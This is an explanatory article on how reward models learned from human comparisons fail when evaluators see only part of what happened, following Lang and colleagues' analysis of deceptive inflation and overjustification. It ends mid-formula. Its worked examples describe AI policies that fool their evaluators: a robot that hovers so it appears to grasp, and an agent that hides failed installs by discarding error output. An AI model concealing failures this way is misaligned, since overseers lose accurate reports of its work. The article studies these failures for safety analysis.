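# How learned reward models fall short of the true return under partial observability

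## Returns, reward models and who sees what

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on tasks whose goal nobody can write down as a formula. People, or models standing in for them, judge samples of the system's behaviour. Developers fit a function, called the reward model, to those judgements and then train the system to score well on it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, list ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 and Claude among the systems fine-tuned this way. The judges often see only part of what happened. For example, someone rating a coding agent may read its closing summary but none of the log behind it. The trained system can then score well on the reward model while doing worse, by the judge's own values, than a system trained on those values directly. How much worse it does depends on who lacks which information.

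### States, rewards and returns

The basic model is the Markov decision process, described in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), in which an agent acts in steps. At each step the world is in some state. The agent takes an action and earns a numerical reward, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, not on anything earlier. A policy is the rule that picks the action in each state, possibly at random. A trajectory is one run from start to finish. Its return, G, is the sum of the rewards along it, often with a discount factor γ that shrinks later rewards. J is the average of G over the trajectories a policy produces.

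A robot fetches a glass in three steps: it goes to the kitchen, picks up the glass and brings it back. The first two steps each have a reward of −1 for the energy used, and delivery has a reward of 5, so the return is G = −1 − 1 + 5 = 3. (With γ = 0.9 it would be −1 − 0.9 + 4.05 = 2.15, but the sums below leave out discounting.) That return assumes a quick grab that succeeds, but a quick grab breaks the glass one time in five. When the glass breaks, the second reward is −4 and there is nothing to deliver, so the return is −1 − 4 + 0 = −5. A careful grip never fails, but its reward is −2 instead of −1, so the return is −1 − 2 + 5 = 2.

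The quick policy has J = 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−5) = 1.4, and the careful policy has J = 2. The quick policy is therefore worse, even though it produces the best single trajectory. This matters whenever people judge individual trajectories but developers want a good policy.

If these rewards express what the person judging the robot (the evaluator) really values, then G is the true return.

### From comparisons to a policy

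Usually nobody can supply the reward numbers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people for comparisons instead, because people gave those more consistently than absolute scores. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games and picked the better clip. At the same time, a neural network was fitted to their choices, and the policy trained on the network's rewards while generating new behaviour for the contractors to compare.

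Fitting a reward to choices requires an assumption about how returns produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(evaluator prefers a to b) = σ(β(G(a) − G(b))), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β is a positive number that sets how reliably the evaluator picks the better option. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an older form of the rule, in which each item has a positive strength p and i beats j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as an exponential turns this into the sigmoid. Christiano and colleagues compare the rule to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. With β = 1, an evaluator who sees everything prefers the successful quick grab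 (return 3) to the careful one (return 2) 73% of the time, and the careful one to the breakage (return −5) 99.9% of the time. Raising β to 5 increases the first figure to 99.3%.

Fitting then means choosing the reward model that makes the recorded choices most probable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard three-phase pipeline for language models, where a trajectory is typically one answer to a prompt. Developers first fine-tune a model on good examples. They then sample pairs of answers from it, collect preferences and fit the reward model r by minimising the average of −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer)). Finally, they train the policy to maximise r minus a penalty. The penalty is a weight λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have drifted from the starting model's.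 Developers include it partly because the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it was fitted on.

Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy without an explicit reward model. Under that penalised objective, the reward r equals λ times the log of the ratio between the best policy's probability for an answer and the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two answers to that prompt are compared. Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry rule gives a loss in terms of the policy's probabilities, so developers can train the policy directly on the comparisons, with the reward model implicit in it.

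### Why full observation makes the problem solvable in principle

The sigmoid is one-to-one, so it can be inverted. If an evaluator prefers a to b with probability P, then G(a) − G(b) = (1/β) log(P / (1 − P)). For example, a preference rate of 73.1% at β = 1 corresponds to a difference in return of 1. With unlimited comparisons, every preference rate is known exactly, and so is every difference in return.

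Suppose we arbitrarily set the return of the robot's careful trajectory to 0. The comparisons then put the successful quick grab at 1 and the breakage at −7, which is each true return shifted down by 2. The quick policy now averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−7) = −0.6, so the careful policy still wins by 0.6. Adding a constant to every return adds the same constant to every policy's J, so it cannot change which policy is best. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), and Lang and colleagues restate, that when the evaluator sees whole trajectories and follows the Bradley-Terry rule, comparisons determine G up to an additive constant, and therefore determine the optimal policy. Not knowing β doesn't change the optimal policy either, because it only rescales all returns by the same positive factor.

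The reward at each step is still not fully determined. Adding 3 to the robot's reward for reaching the kitchen and subtracting 3 at the next step would not change any return. Such changes are examples of potential shaping, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward for some function Φ of the state. Along a trajectory, the additions cancel except at the ends. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons of whole trajectories determine the rewards except for potential shaping, with Φ equal across all starting states, and the rewards for transitions that never occur. Neither exception affects the best policy in the environment where the comparisons were made.

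The result depends on the evaluator making mistakes, because the error rate shows how much better one trajectory is than another. An evaluator who never erred would reveal only that quick success ranks above careful success, which ranks above breakage. That ranking fits a breakage return of −5, but it also fits 1.9, in which case the quick policy would average 2.78 and beat the careful one. Skalse and colleagues make the general point that noiseless comparisons carry only ordinal information, which is not enough when outcomes are random.

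So the result depends heavily on the exact form of the errors. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, even when one option is clearly better, and included this in the model they fitted. Suppose the robot's evaluator behaves that way but the developer inverts the plain sigmoid. The evaluator prefers the quick success to the careful trajectory 70.8% of the time, and the careful trajectory to the breakage 94.9% of the time. Inverting these rates gives estimated differences of 0.89 and 2.93, but the true differences are 1 and 7. Breakage looks far less bad than it is, so the quick policy comes out ahead by about 0.12 and the developer deploys the wrong policy, even with unlimited data from an evaluator who saw everything.

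Comparisons alone no longer determine the scores if the noise differs from item to item and the developer has to estimate it. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves this for Gaussian noise and shows that extra labels recording whether each answer clears two fixed thresholds restore identifiability. What comparisons can identify also depends on whether people judge a clip by the reward it contains or by how far its actions fall short of optimal ones. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites earlier work in which the second assumption has better identifiability properties. Lang and colleagues concede that real people are not Boltzmann rational, but they keep the assumption as an optimistic one and expect practice to be at least as bad as their model.

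Real data are also finite and cover only some behaviour. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless volleys. A shortfall in true return is therefore not by itself evidence of partial observability.

### Observations and belief states

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives an observation instead of the state itself. The observation's probability depends on the state and the last action, and several states may produce the same observation. Kaelbling and colleagues show that the agent loses nothing by summarising its whole history in a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state. To update the belief state by Bayes' rule, the agent calculates how likely each state is after the last action, weights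 each state by how likely it was to produce the new observation, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

Their small example is a corridor of four squares with a goal in the third. The other three look identical, and an agent is equally likely to start in any of them. It tries to move east, which succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends it west. If a wall blocks the move, it stays in place. If the agent does not see the goal after this move, its belief over the four squares is 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second move east, still without seeing the goal, its belief is 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The agent is now fairly sure it is at the east end, even though all the squares it has seen look the same.

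Computing this requires the true transition and observation probabilities, which an agent that has to learn its environment does not have.

### Three kinds of missing information

"Partial observability" is ambiguous unless we specify whose view is partial. Three cases recur in the literature, and learned reward models fail differently in each.

The evaluator may not see the state. In the setting Lang and colleagues study, the policy has access to the full state, but the human who compares its trajectories sees only observations and infers the rest using a belief, B, about what probably happened. In their running example, an agent installing software can suppress error messages, so the human sees a log without errors. The comparisons then reflect how good a trajectory looks to the human (its observed return) rather than how good it was. B differs from an agent's belief state because it belongs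 to the evaluator and need not obey Bayes' rule. Christiano and colleagues encountered a mild version of this problem in 2017. The standard robotics tasks penalise large motor torques, but a person watching a video cannot see torque, so they deleted that penalty from the true reward. This made the experiment fair, but in a deployed system nobody can delete the part of the evaluator's values that the evaluator cannot check.

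The learner may not see the state. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, describe an assistant that sees a user's text and clicks but not the user's goals and interpretations. Two histories can end in the same observation but deserve different expected rewards. In the corridor, the agent sees a blank square both before any move and after two moves east, but the chance that it is in the last blank square rises from 33% to 74%. A reward model that uses only the current observation must give both moments the same score. Reward models built on belief states can distinguish them, but they depend on an estimated model of the environment.

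Finally, the learner may see the environment perfectly and still not see the evaluator's internal state. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a reader whose amusement, frustration, or confidence that a text is leading to something changes while reading. These states affect the reader's satisfaction at each point, so the same sentence can earn different rewards depending on what came before it, even if the evaluator is not mistaken about anything. Lang and colleagues assume that the human has no such state.

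### What counts as falling short

The shortfall of a policy trained on a reward model should be measured against the best return possible with the agent's observations, rather than the return of an agent that sees the full state. Kaelbling and colleagues' tiger problem shows how different these can be. A tiger stands behind one of two doors. Opening the other door gives a reward of 10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening gives −1 and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. After either door is opened, the tiger is again placed behind a random door. With three steps available, the best policy listens twice and opens a door only if both sounds agree, for an expected return of J = 2.72. An agent that could see the tiger would earn 30. The gap of more than 27 exists because the agent can't see the tiger, so a better reward model would not reduce it.

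A policy's true return should therefore be compared with the highest J that policies using the same observations can achieve. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, define the best achievable J separately for each such class, and Kausik and colleagues likewise fix a class of policies before they define the optimal one. The class also depends on what a policy can remember. A policy that acts on an exact belief state can match any policy that remembers everything, but the best policy without memory can be arbitrarily worse than the best one with it. This is a known result restated in *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs* (2022), although the gap was within 20% in 60% of the instances tested there. In the setting of Lang and colleagues, the policy sees the full state, so it should be compared with the best policy that also sees the full state,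 however little the evaluator sees.

Regret is the distance from that yardstick:

Regret(π) = (highest J in the class) − J(π).

The robot's quick policy has a regret of 0.6. Kausik and colleagues sum regret over all the policies an algorithm tries while it learns, but one term is enough for a policy that has finished training.

Experimenters rarely know the maximum of J, so they usually compare against a policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues did this on eight simulated robotics tasks, where policies trained from 700 human comparisons nearly matched the baseline. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons generated from the true reward, their method slightly outperformed the baseline, perhaps because the learned reward signalled progress earlier. The baseline must therefore have fallen short of the maximum, and measuring against such a baseline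 can understate regret.

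## What a reward model learns from an evaluator's partial view

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, attribute the failure to the evaluators' beliefs. The evaluators sometimes mistook a hand in front of a ball for a hand holding it, and so gave positive feedback to the wrong behaviour. The model that Lang and colleagues published in 2024 shows exactly what standard training learns from such feedback.

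### From a trajectory to a fitted return

A policy produces a trajectory s, but the evaluator sees only a sequence of observations, o. Suppose for now that observations are deterministic, so that a given trajectory always produces the same sequence, o = O(s). The observations can still be ambiguous, because several trajectories may produce the same o.

After seeing o, the evaluator assigns a probability B(s′ | o) to each trajectory s′ that might have happened. The return the evaluator expects is the average of the true return under those probabilities:

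(B·G)(o) = Σ B(s′ | o) G(s′), summed over all trajectories s′.

In this notation, B is a matrix with a row for each observation sequence and a column for each trajectory, and each row sums to 1. Nothing else constrains B, so the evaluator may value the right things and still be badly wrong about what happened.

Lang and colleagues then apply the Bradley-Terry rule to these expected returns instead of the true ones:

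P(evaluator prefers o₁ to o₂) = σ(β((B·G)(o₁) − (B·G)(o₂))).

The developer, however, assumes that the evaluator saw everything, and looks for a return function G̃ that satisfies P = σ(β(G̃(s₁) − G̃(s₂))). As under full observation, unlimited comparisons give the developer P exactly, and inverting the sigmoid shows that the two expressions inside it must be equal:

G̃(s₁) − G̃(s₂) = (B·G)(O(s₁)) − (B·G)(O(s₂)).

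If we hold s₂ fixed as a reference, every term that depends on it is constant, so G̃(s) = (B·G)(O(s)) + constant. The first term is the observed return, G_obs(s). Reinforcement learning on the fitted function therefore maximises J_obs(π), the average of G_obs over the trajectories that π produces.

The true objective, J, weights each trajectory's return by how often the trajectory happens. J_obs weights it by the average probability the evaluator gives the trajectory after watching the policy. So training rewards a policy for making the evaluator believe that high-return trajectories happened.

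In the derivation, G̃ can take any value on any trajectory. Many reward models instead score each step and add up the scores. These models might only approximate G_obs, which is not always a sum of per-step scores because a late observation can change what the evaluator believes about an earlier step.

### The robot hand in numbers

OpenAI published no figures for the robot hand, so the numbers here are illustrative. A grasp is worth 1 and anything else 0. An attempt succeeds 60% of the time, and the camera clearly shows the failures. When the video shows the hand over the ball, the evaluator believes with probability 0.9 that the hand is holding it.

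| What happens | What the video shows | G | G_obs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot grasps the ball | Hand over ball | 1 | 0.9 |
| The robot tries and misses | A miss | 0 | 0 |
| The robot hovers in front of the ball | Hand over ball | 0 | 0.9 |

A policy that always tries has J = 0.6 and J_obs = 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. A policy that always hovers has J = 0 and J_obs = 0.9. Training therefore selects the hovering policy, which has a regret of 0.6. Lang and colleagues call this kind of gain deceptive inflation.

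A more sceptical evaluator would not help. If the evaluator believes in the grasp with probability q, hovering looks worth q and trying looks worth only 0.6q, because hovering never produces a visible failure. Even at q = 0.1, hovering still looks better, at 0.1 compared with 0.06.

The evaluator also cannot fix this by answering the comparisons differently. Lang and colleagues prove this with an example of the same structure. Real grasps and hovering produce the same video, so they must get the same fitted score, x. Let y be the score of a visible miss. If x is greater than y, hovering is the best policy. If y is greater than x, the best policy is to miss on purpose. If they are equal, every policy ties. Trying to grasp the object is therefore never the single best policy, whatever answers the evaluator gives.

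Changing the video did work. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. In the model, a perfect version of this fix splits one ambiguous observation into two clear ones, so G_obs is 1 for a grasp and 0 for hovering.

### Why more comparisons do not help

With β = 1, the evaluator prefers a hand-over-ball video to a visible miss 71.1% of the time, and chooses at random between a real grasp and a hover. With a thousand comparisons of the first kind, the developer can estimate the 71.1% with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, and with a million, about 0.05. More comparisons therefore give the developer a more precise estimate of the wrong value for hovering, 0.9. Testing the reward model on fresh comparisons from the same evaluator would not expose the mistake either, because the model would predict them as well as any model could.

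Ordinary estimation error is a separate problem, which Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. A reward model can have a low error on its data and still produce a policy with high regret, mainly because optimisation moves the policy towards behaviour that was rare in the data. They prove that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low regret even in the worst case, although no fixed error level is low enough for every data distribution. According to a LessWrong summary of the paper, deep learning often does better than the worst case, and it remains an open question how much of the trouble seen in practice comes from this source. The guarantee does not help with the robot hand, because the error that reaches zero there is measured against the evaluator's labels.

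Earlier experiments in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) isolate estimation error well. The researchers generated comparisons from the true reward with Bradley-Terry noise, so their simulated evaluator missed nothing. They trained a policy and a reward model together, froze the reward model, and used it to train a new policy from scratch. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, they collected 2,000 comparisons in every run but varied the original policy's training from 1 million to 8 million steps. Longer training improved the original policy but made the new policy worse. The researchers hypothesise that a well-trained policy supplies mostly high-reward clips, so the reward model learns little about the clumsy behaviour a new policy starts with.

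Their second case was a grid with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in one of them. The original policies rarely visited the other room, and single neural networks sometimes assigned spuriously high rewards there. Some new policies had a true return near zero. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original, because the networks' errors in the other room partly cancelled out.

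Averaging would not help with the robot hand, since all five networks would learn the same 0.9. Retraining from scratch would not reveal a discrepancy either, because the new policy would hover just like the old one. Some rewards do still work when new policies are trained on them. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), new policies trained on rewards that the paper's method had corrected using preferences were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, though the glucose policy deteriorated when it trained for much longer than the original.

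### Removing the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same problem, because the policy implicitly encodes whatever return function explains the comparisons. Lang and colleagues derive this from a theorem by Hejna and Sadigh about inverse preference learning, a family of methods that includes DPO. If the comparisons come from partial observations, the implicit return is G_obs.

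Suppose a chatbot can give a correct answer, a wrong answer that looks just as good to the evaluator, or an obviously wrong answer. The first two look worth 0.9 and the third 0, with β = 1 and a penalty weight of λ = 0.3. At its optimum, DPO multiplies the starting model's probabilities of the correct answer and the convincing wrong answer by the same factor, which is e^(0.9/0.3), or about 20, times the factor for the obviously wrong answer.

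### When observations are random

So far, each trajectory has produced one fixed observation. Suppose instead that a second camera shows the gap between hand and ball in half of all hovering runs. The evaluator values those runs at 0 and the rest at 0.9. We can extend G_obs to this case by averaging over observations, which gives 0.45 for hovering, but standard training no longer recovers that number.

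The developer knows which trajectory was shown but not which footage the evaluator saw, so the recorded preference rate is an average of several sigmoids. With β = 5, the evaluator prefers a hover to a visible miss 98.9% of the time when the gap is hidden and 50% of the time when it is visible, which averages to 74.5%. Inverting the sigmoid at that rate gives a return difference of 0.21 instead of the true average, 0.45. The same calculation puts hovering 0.21 below a trajectory that always looks worth 0.9. Together, these differences put that trajectory 0.42 above the miss, but comparing the two directly gives 0.9. No return function fits all three comparisons, so the result depends on which pairs the developer collects. This is why the derivation requires deterministic observations.

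In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the footage the evaluator happened to see. They prove that under hidden context, when all pairs are equally likely to come up, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability of beating another option. The Borda count depends little on how much an option wins or loses by.

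In their simulation, options ranged from 0 to 1. An option a had utility a if it was below 0.8, and otherwise had utility 2a or 0 with equal probability. Expected utility therefore rises steadily from 0 to 1. The fitted utility instead followed the Borda count, which drops from about 0.9 to 0.45 at 0.8.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted ranking matches the ranking by expected utility if the hidden context adds independent noise with the same, reasonably ordinary distribution to every option. Uniformly grainy footage might come close to meeting this condition, but a camera that shows only some hovering does not. Even when the condition holds, the theorem guarantees only the order of the options, which is not enough to choose between policies with random outcomes. They also prove that, in general, no algorithm can always recover even the order of expected utilities from such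 comparisons, however many it gets.

### How much depends on the model of the evaluator

The exact value of G_obs depends on the assumption that evaluators compute expected returns and choose with Boltzmann noise, but the robot hand's failure does not. An evaluator who judged only the most likely trajectory would value every hand-over-ball video at 1, and hovering would still score higher than trying to grasp the ball. The failure depends on hovering looking the same as a successful grasp, and on real attempts sometimes visibly failing.

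Beliefs about complete trajectories are also implausible, since nobody watching a robot assigns probabilities to every possible sequence of joint positions. Lang and Forré replace them with beliefs about features, which are higher-level properties the evaluator cares about. The true return is the sum of each feature's actual strength times its value, but the evaluator uses the strength each feature seems to have. In the robot example, the only relevant feature is holding the ball. It has a value of 1 and a believed strength of 0.9, so the evaluator again values the hovering video at 0.9. This version also shows that G_obs can differ from G when evaluators see everything but lack the competence to judge it, such as someone who reads an entire mathematical proof and can't tell whether it is correct.

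The derivation also assumes that B stays the same throughout data collection. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give some reason to doubt this. They showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well and another a video of the car drifting across lanes and crashing. Both groups then compared the same pairs of clips, in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. With 46 people in each group, those who had seen the crashes favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third that had seen no video.

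The clips hid nothing important, so the experiment concerns beliefs about what the car could do rather than what it had done. But someone who has just watched a robot drop ten balls will probably read an ambiguous video differently from someone who has watched it succeed. If beliefs drift this way and the developer pools all the comparisons, the recorded rates are again averages of sigmoids, and G_obs cannot be recovered cleanly, for the same reason as with random observations.

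### An evaluator who knows the policy

In one special case the gap disappears. Suppose the evaluator knows the policy, the environment's transition probabilities and how observations arise, and applies Bayes' rule perfectly. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs then equals J, even when observations are random. The evaluator's estimate after each observation is the correct conditional average of G, and averaging these estimates over all the observations the policy produces gives the overall average:

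J_obs(π) = Σ P(o | π) E[G | o, π] = E[G | π] = J(π).

An evaluator who knows that the robot always hovers values the hand-over-ball video at 0. One who knows that it always tries values the same video at 1, because failures are visible, and J_obs is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Both policies get their true value. An evaluator who knows the policy could work out its expected return without the video.

Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic. Training also undermines them, because it changes the policy after the evaluator has judged it. Suppose the robot always tries to grasp the ball, and the evaluator correctly values hand-over-ball videos at 1 under that policy. The reward model fitted to those judgements gives 1 to every such video, so the robot can raise its score from 0.6 to 1 by hovering its hand over the ball instead.

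Collecting new judgements after each round of training does not solve this. For example, a robot might hover in one run out of sixteen (6.25%) and try to grasp the ball in the rest, succeeding in 56.25% of all runs. A belief of 0.9 is then correct, and J and J_obs are both 0.5625. If the robot starts hovering in half its runs while the reward model stays fixed, J_obs rises to 0.72 and J falls to 0.3. An ideal evaluator would then lower the belief to 0.375. Under the updated reward model, always hovering scores 0.375 and always trying scores 0.225, so the reward still favours hovering. This stops only when the robot never grasps the ball. Every video then gets a reward of 0, so the robot has no incentive to return to grasping.

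The equality J_obs = J holds when evaluators judge each policy using the belief appropriate to it. But a reward model gives each trajectory a fixed score, whichever policy produced it. Dandekar and colleagues recommend regularly showing evaluators representative behaviour from the current policy, which should keep their beliefs about its abilities up to date. For the robot hand, though, an evaluator with perfectly up-to-date beliefs would still give a grasp and a hover the same score.

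## Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The hovering robot gains observed return by looking better than it is, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. In the opposite failure, overjustification, a policy loses true return by doing worse work to avoid looking worse than it is. They prove that if training on G_obs picks a worse policy than the best one, and the best one did not look equally good, at least one of these failures has occurred.

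### Overestimation and underestimation

For a single trajectory s, the evaluator's errors are:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)), the overestimation error

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)), the underestimation error

On any trajectory, at most one of the overestimation and underestimation errors is positive. Their averages over the trajectories a policy π produces, Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π), can both be positive. Suppose the robot hovers in one run out of sixteen and grasps the ball in nine. If the human can't tell these runs apart, the correct belief that the robot grasped the ball is 0.9. Each hover then looks 0.9 too good, and each grasp looks 0.1 too bad. The average errors are 0.0625 × 0.9 and 0.5625 × 0.1, which are both about 0.056, so they cancel. A positive overestimation error therefore doesn't show that the human is gullible, since anyone who can't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones will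 overrate some of the bad ones.

Both failures are defined relative to a reference policy, π_ref:

Deceptive inflation: Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref)

Overjustification: Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref)

Reducing underestimation is normally good because it gives the evaluator a more accurate picture. It becomes a failure, called overjustification, when it lowers the true return. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could describe last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan, but instead spends the whole hour describing it. The adviser learns more about what the student did, but they never discuss what to do next. The term comes from an effect in psychology in which people come to depend on external motivation to keep working.

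### Why at least one failure must occur

The proof takes a few lines. On every trajectory, E⁺(s) − E⁻(s) = G_obs(s) − G(s), since only the error that matches the sign of the gap is nonzero. Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives

Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

Let π* be a policy with the highest J and π_obs a policy with the highest J_obs, and suppose that neither is also best by the other measure. Then π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J than π*, so J_obs − J is larger for π_obs. Since this difference equals Ē⁺ − Ē⁻, π_obs must have a higher Ē⁺ or a lower Ē⁻ than π*. If its Ē⁺ is higher, it shows deceptive inflation, because its J_obs is also higher. If its Ē⁻ is lower, it shows overjustification, because its J is also lower.

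Subtracting the equation for π* from the one for π_obs shows how the amounts add up:

rise in Ē⁺ + fall in Ē⁻ = gain in J_obs + loss in J.

The loss in J is the regret, so regret can never exceed the total change in the two errors. When the robot switches from always trying to always hovering, J_obs rises by 0.36 and J falls by 0.6, for a total of 0.96. Of this, 0.9 is new overestimation. The other 0.06 is underestimation that disappears because the robot no longer makes real grasps for the evaluator to underrate. The hovering robot therefore meets the definitions of both deceptive inflation and overjustification. It isn't justifying its work in the ordinary sense, but the definition of overjustification doesn't require the fall in underestimation to be the reason for the loss.

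Only the claim that training maximises J_obs requires deterministic observations. The rest of the argument applies to any two policies where one has a higher J_obs but a lower true return. The difference in J_obs must be strict. If the policies tied, the worse one could have a higher overestimation error without any gain in observed return, and neither definition would have to apply.

### Hiding a failed installation

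In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent installs Nvidia's graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on its graphics cards. The evaluator sees only a log. Installing the drivers has a reward of 1, installing CUDA has a reward of 10, and a failed attempt at CUDA has a reward of −5. The agent can add `2>/dev/null` to the CUDA command, which discards error messages but still lets a success appear in the log. A hidden failure has a reward of −5 − r, where r measures how much the evaluator minds the concealment. CUDA always fails without the drivers. Once they are installed, the agent can stop, attempt CUDA openly, or attempt it with errors hidden, and either kind of attempt succeeds with probability p.

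If the log confirms the drivers and doesn't mention CUDA, the agent either stopped or hid a failure. Let h, the evaluator's suspicion, be the probability it assigns to a hidden failure. The evaluator then values this log at (1 − h) × 1 + h × (−4 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r).

| After the drivers | Log entry for CUDA | G | G_obs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs, with either command | Success | 11 | 11 |
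| An open attempt fails | Error | −4 | −4 |
| A hidden attempt fails | None | −4 − r | 1 − h(5 + r) |
| The agent stops | None | 1 | 1 − h(5 + r) |

Suppose p = 0.5, r = 1 and h = 0.5. The open attempt has J = 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, and its J_obs is the same because the log is unambiguous whether it succeeds or fails. The hidden attempt has J = 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, but its failures look worth −2 instead of −5, so J_obs = 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. Training picks the hidden attempt, with a regret of 0.5. The overestimation error rises from 0 to 1.5, which equals the gain of 1 in J_obs plus the loss of 0.5 in J. Neither policy has underestimation error, so this is deceptive inflation without overjustification.

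We can find the level of suspicion at which this stops. The open and hidden attempts differ only when the installation fails, so p doesn't matter as long as failure is possible. Hiding looks better if a silent log looks better than an error:

1 − h(5 + r) > −4, or h < 5 / (5 + r).

With r = 1 the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%, so an evaluator who thinks a silent log is probably a cover-up can still train the agent to cover up. The agent may instead have stopped, which is so much better than a failure that even a modest chance of it keeps the silent log's value above −4. The threshold falls as the evaluator minds concealment more, to 1/2 at r = 5 and 1/10 at r = 45.

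Above the threshold, training selects the open attempt, which is also the best policy under the true return whenever p is greater than 1/3. So a more sceptical evaluator can solve the problem here, unlike in the robot hand example. That scepticism could be hard to maintain, though, because once the agent attempts every installation openly, silent logs stop appearing and the evaluator gets no new evidence about what they mean.

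### Attempting a hopeless installation

The evaluator's suspicion also causes a problem when the installation is unlikely to work. Suppose p = 0.1, h = 0.9 and r = 1. The best policy is to stop after the drivers, which has J = 1. But the evaluator sees a silent log, suspects a hidden failure, and values stopping at 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4. An open attempt has J = J_obs = 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5, so training selects it, with a regret of 3.5. The agent attempts the installation only because the evaluator prefers an error in the log to no entry. The underestimation error falls from 5.4 to 0 and there is no overestimation, so this is overjustification without deceptive inflation.

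A more trusting evaluator would not help either:

| Suspicion h | J_obs if the agent stops | J_obs of hidden attempt | J_obs of open attempt | Training picks | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | −2.5 | Hidden attempt | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | −2 | −0.7 | −2.5 | Hidden attempt | 4.4 |
| 0.9 | −4.4 | −2.86 | −2.5 | Open attempt | 3.5 |

Stopping always produces a silent log. A hidden attempt produces the same log when it fails, but with probability p it produces a visible success, which looks worth 11. If the silent log looks worth x, the hidden attempt looks worth 11p + (1 − p)x, which is p(11 − x) more than stopping. Since x is never above 1, the hidden attempt looks better than stopping at every level of suspicion, for any p above 0. More suspicion lowers the apparent value of both, but it lowers the value of stopping more, because stopping always produces the silent log.

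In this example, successes are visible and failures can be ambiguous, which favours always trying. The robot hand example favoured never trying because the reverse was true. In principle, the evaluator could stop the agent from trying by preferring a silent log to a confirmed CUDA installation, but this would contradict the evaluator's own values and give the wrong policy once installations became likely to succeed.

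### When success leaves no trace

In Lang and colleagues' other main example, the agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical computing. The default command logs only errors, so a successful installation leaves no entry. A verbose option confirms success but also produces a long output that the evaluator would rather not see. Excluding the reward for Python, which is the same in every case, the reward is 5 for a quiet success, 5 − r for a verbose success (where r is the penalty for the long output), −1 for a failure and 0 for skipping NumPy.

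A silent log can now result from either a quiet success or a skipped installation. If the evaluator gives probability t to the quiet success, it values the log at 5t. With p = 0.5 and r = 1, the options compare as follows.

| Policy | J | J_obs at t = 0.9 | J_obs at t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install quietly | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install verbosely | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skip | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

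Installing quietly is the best policy, but training never picks it. Skipping guarantees the silent log, while a quiet attempt risks a visible error and can at best produce the same log. What training does pick depends on the evaluator's trust. Skipping looks better than installing verbosely if 5t > p(5 − r) − (1 − p), or

t > (p(6 − r) − 1) / 5,

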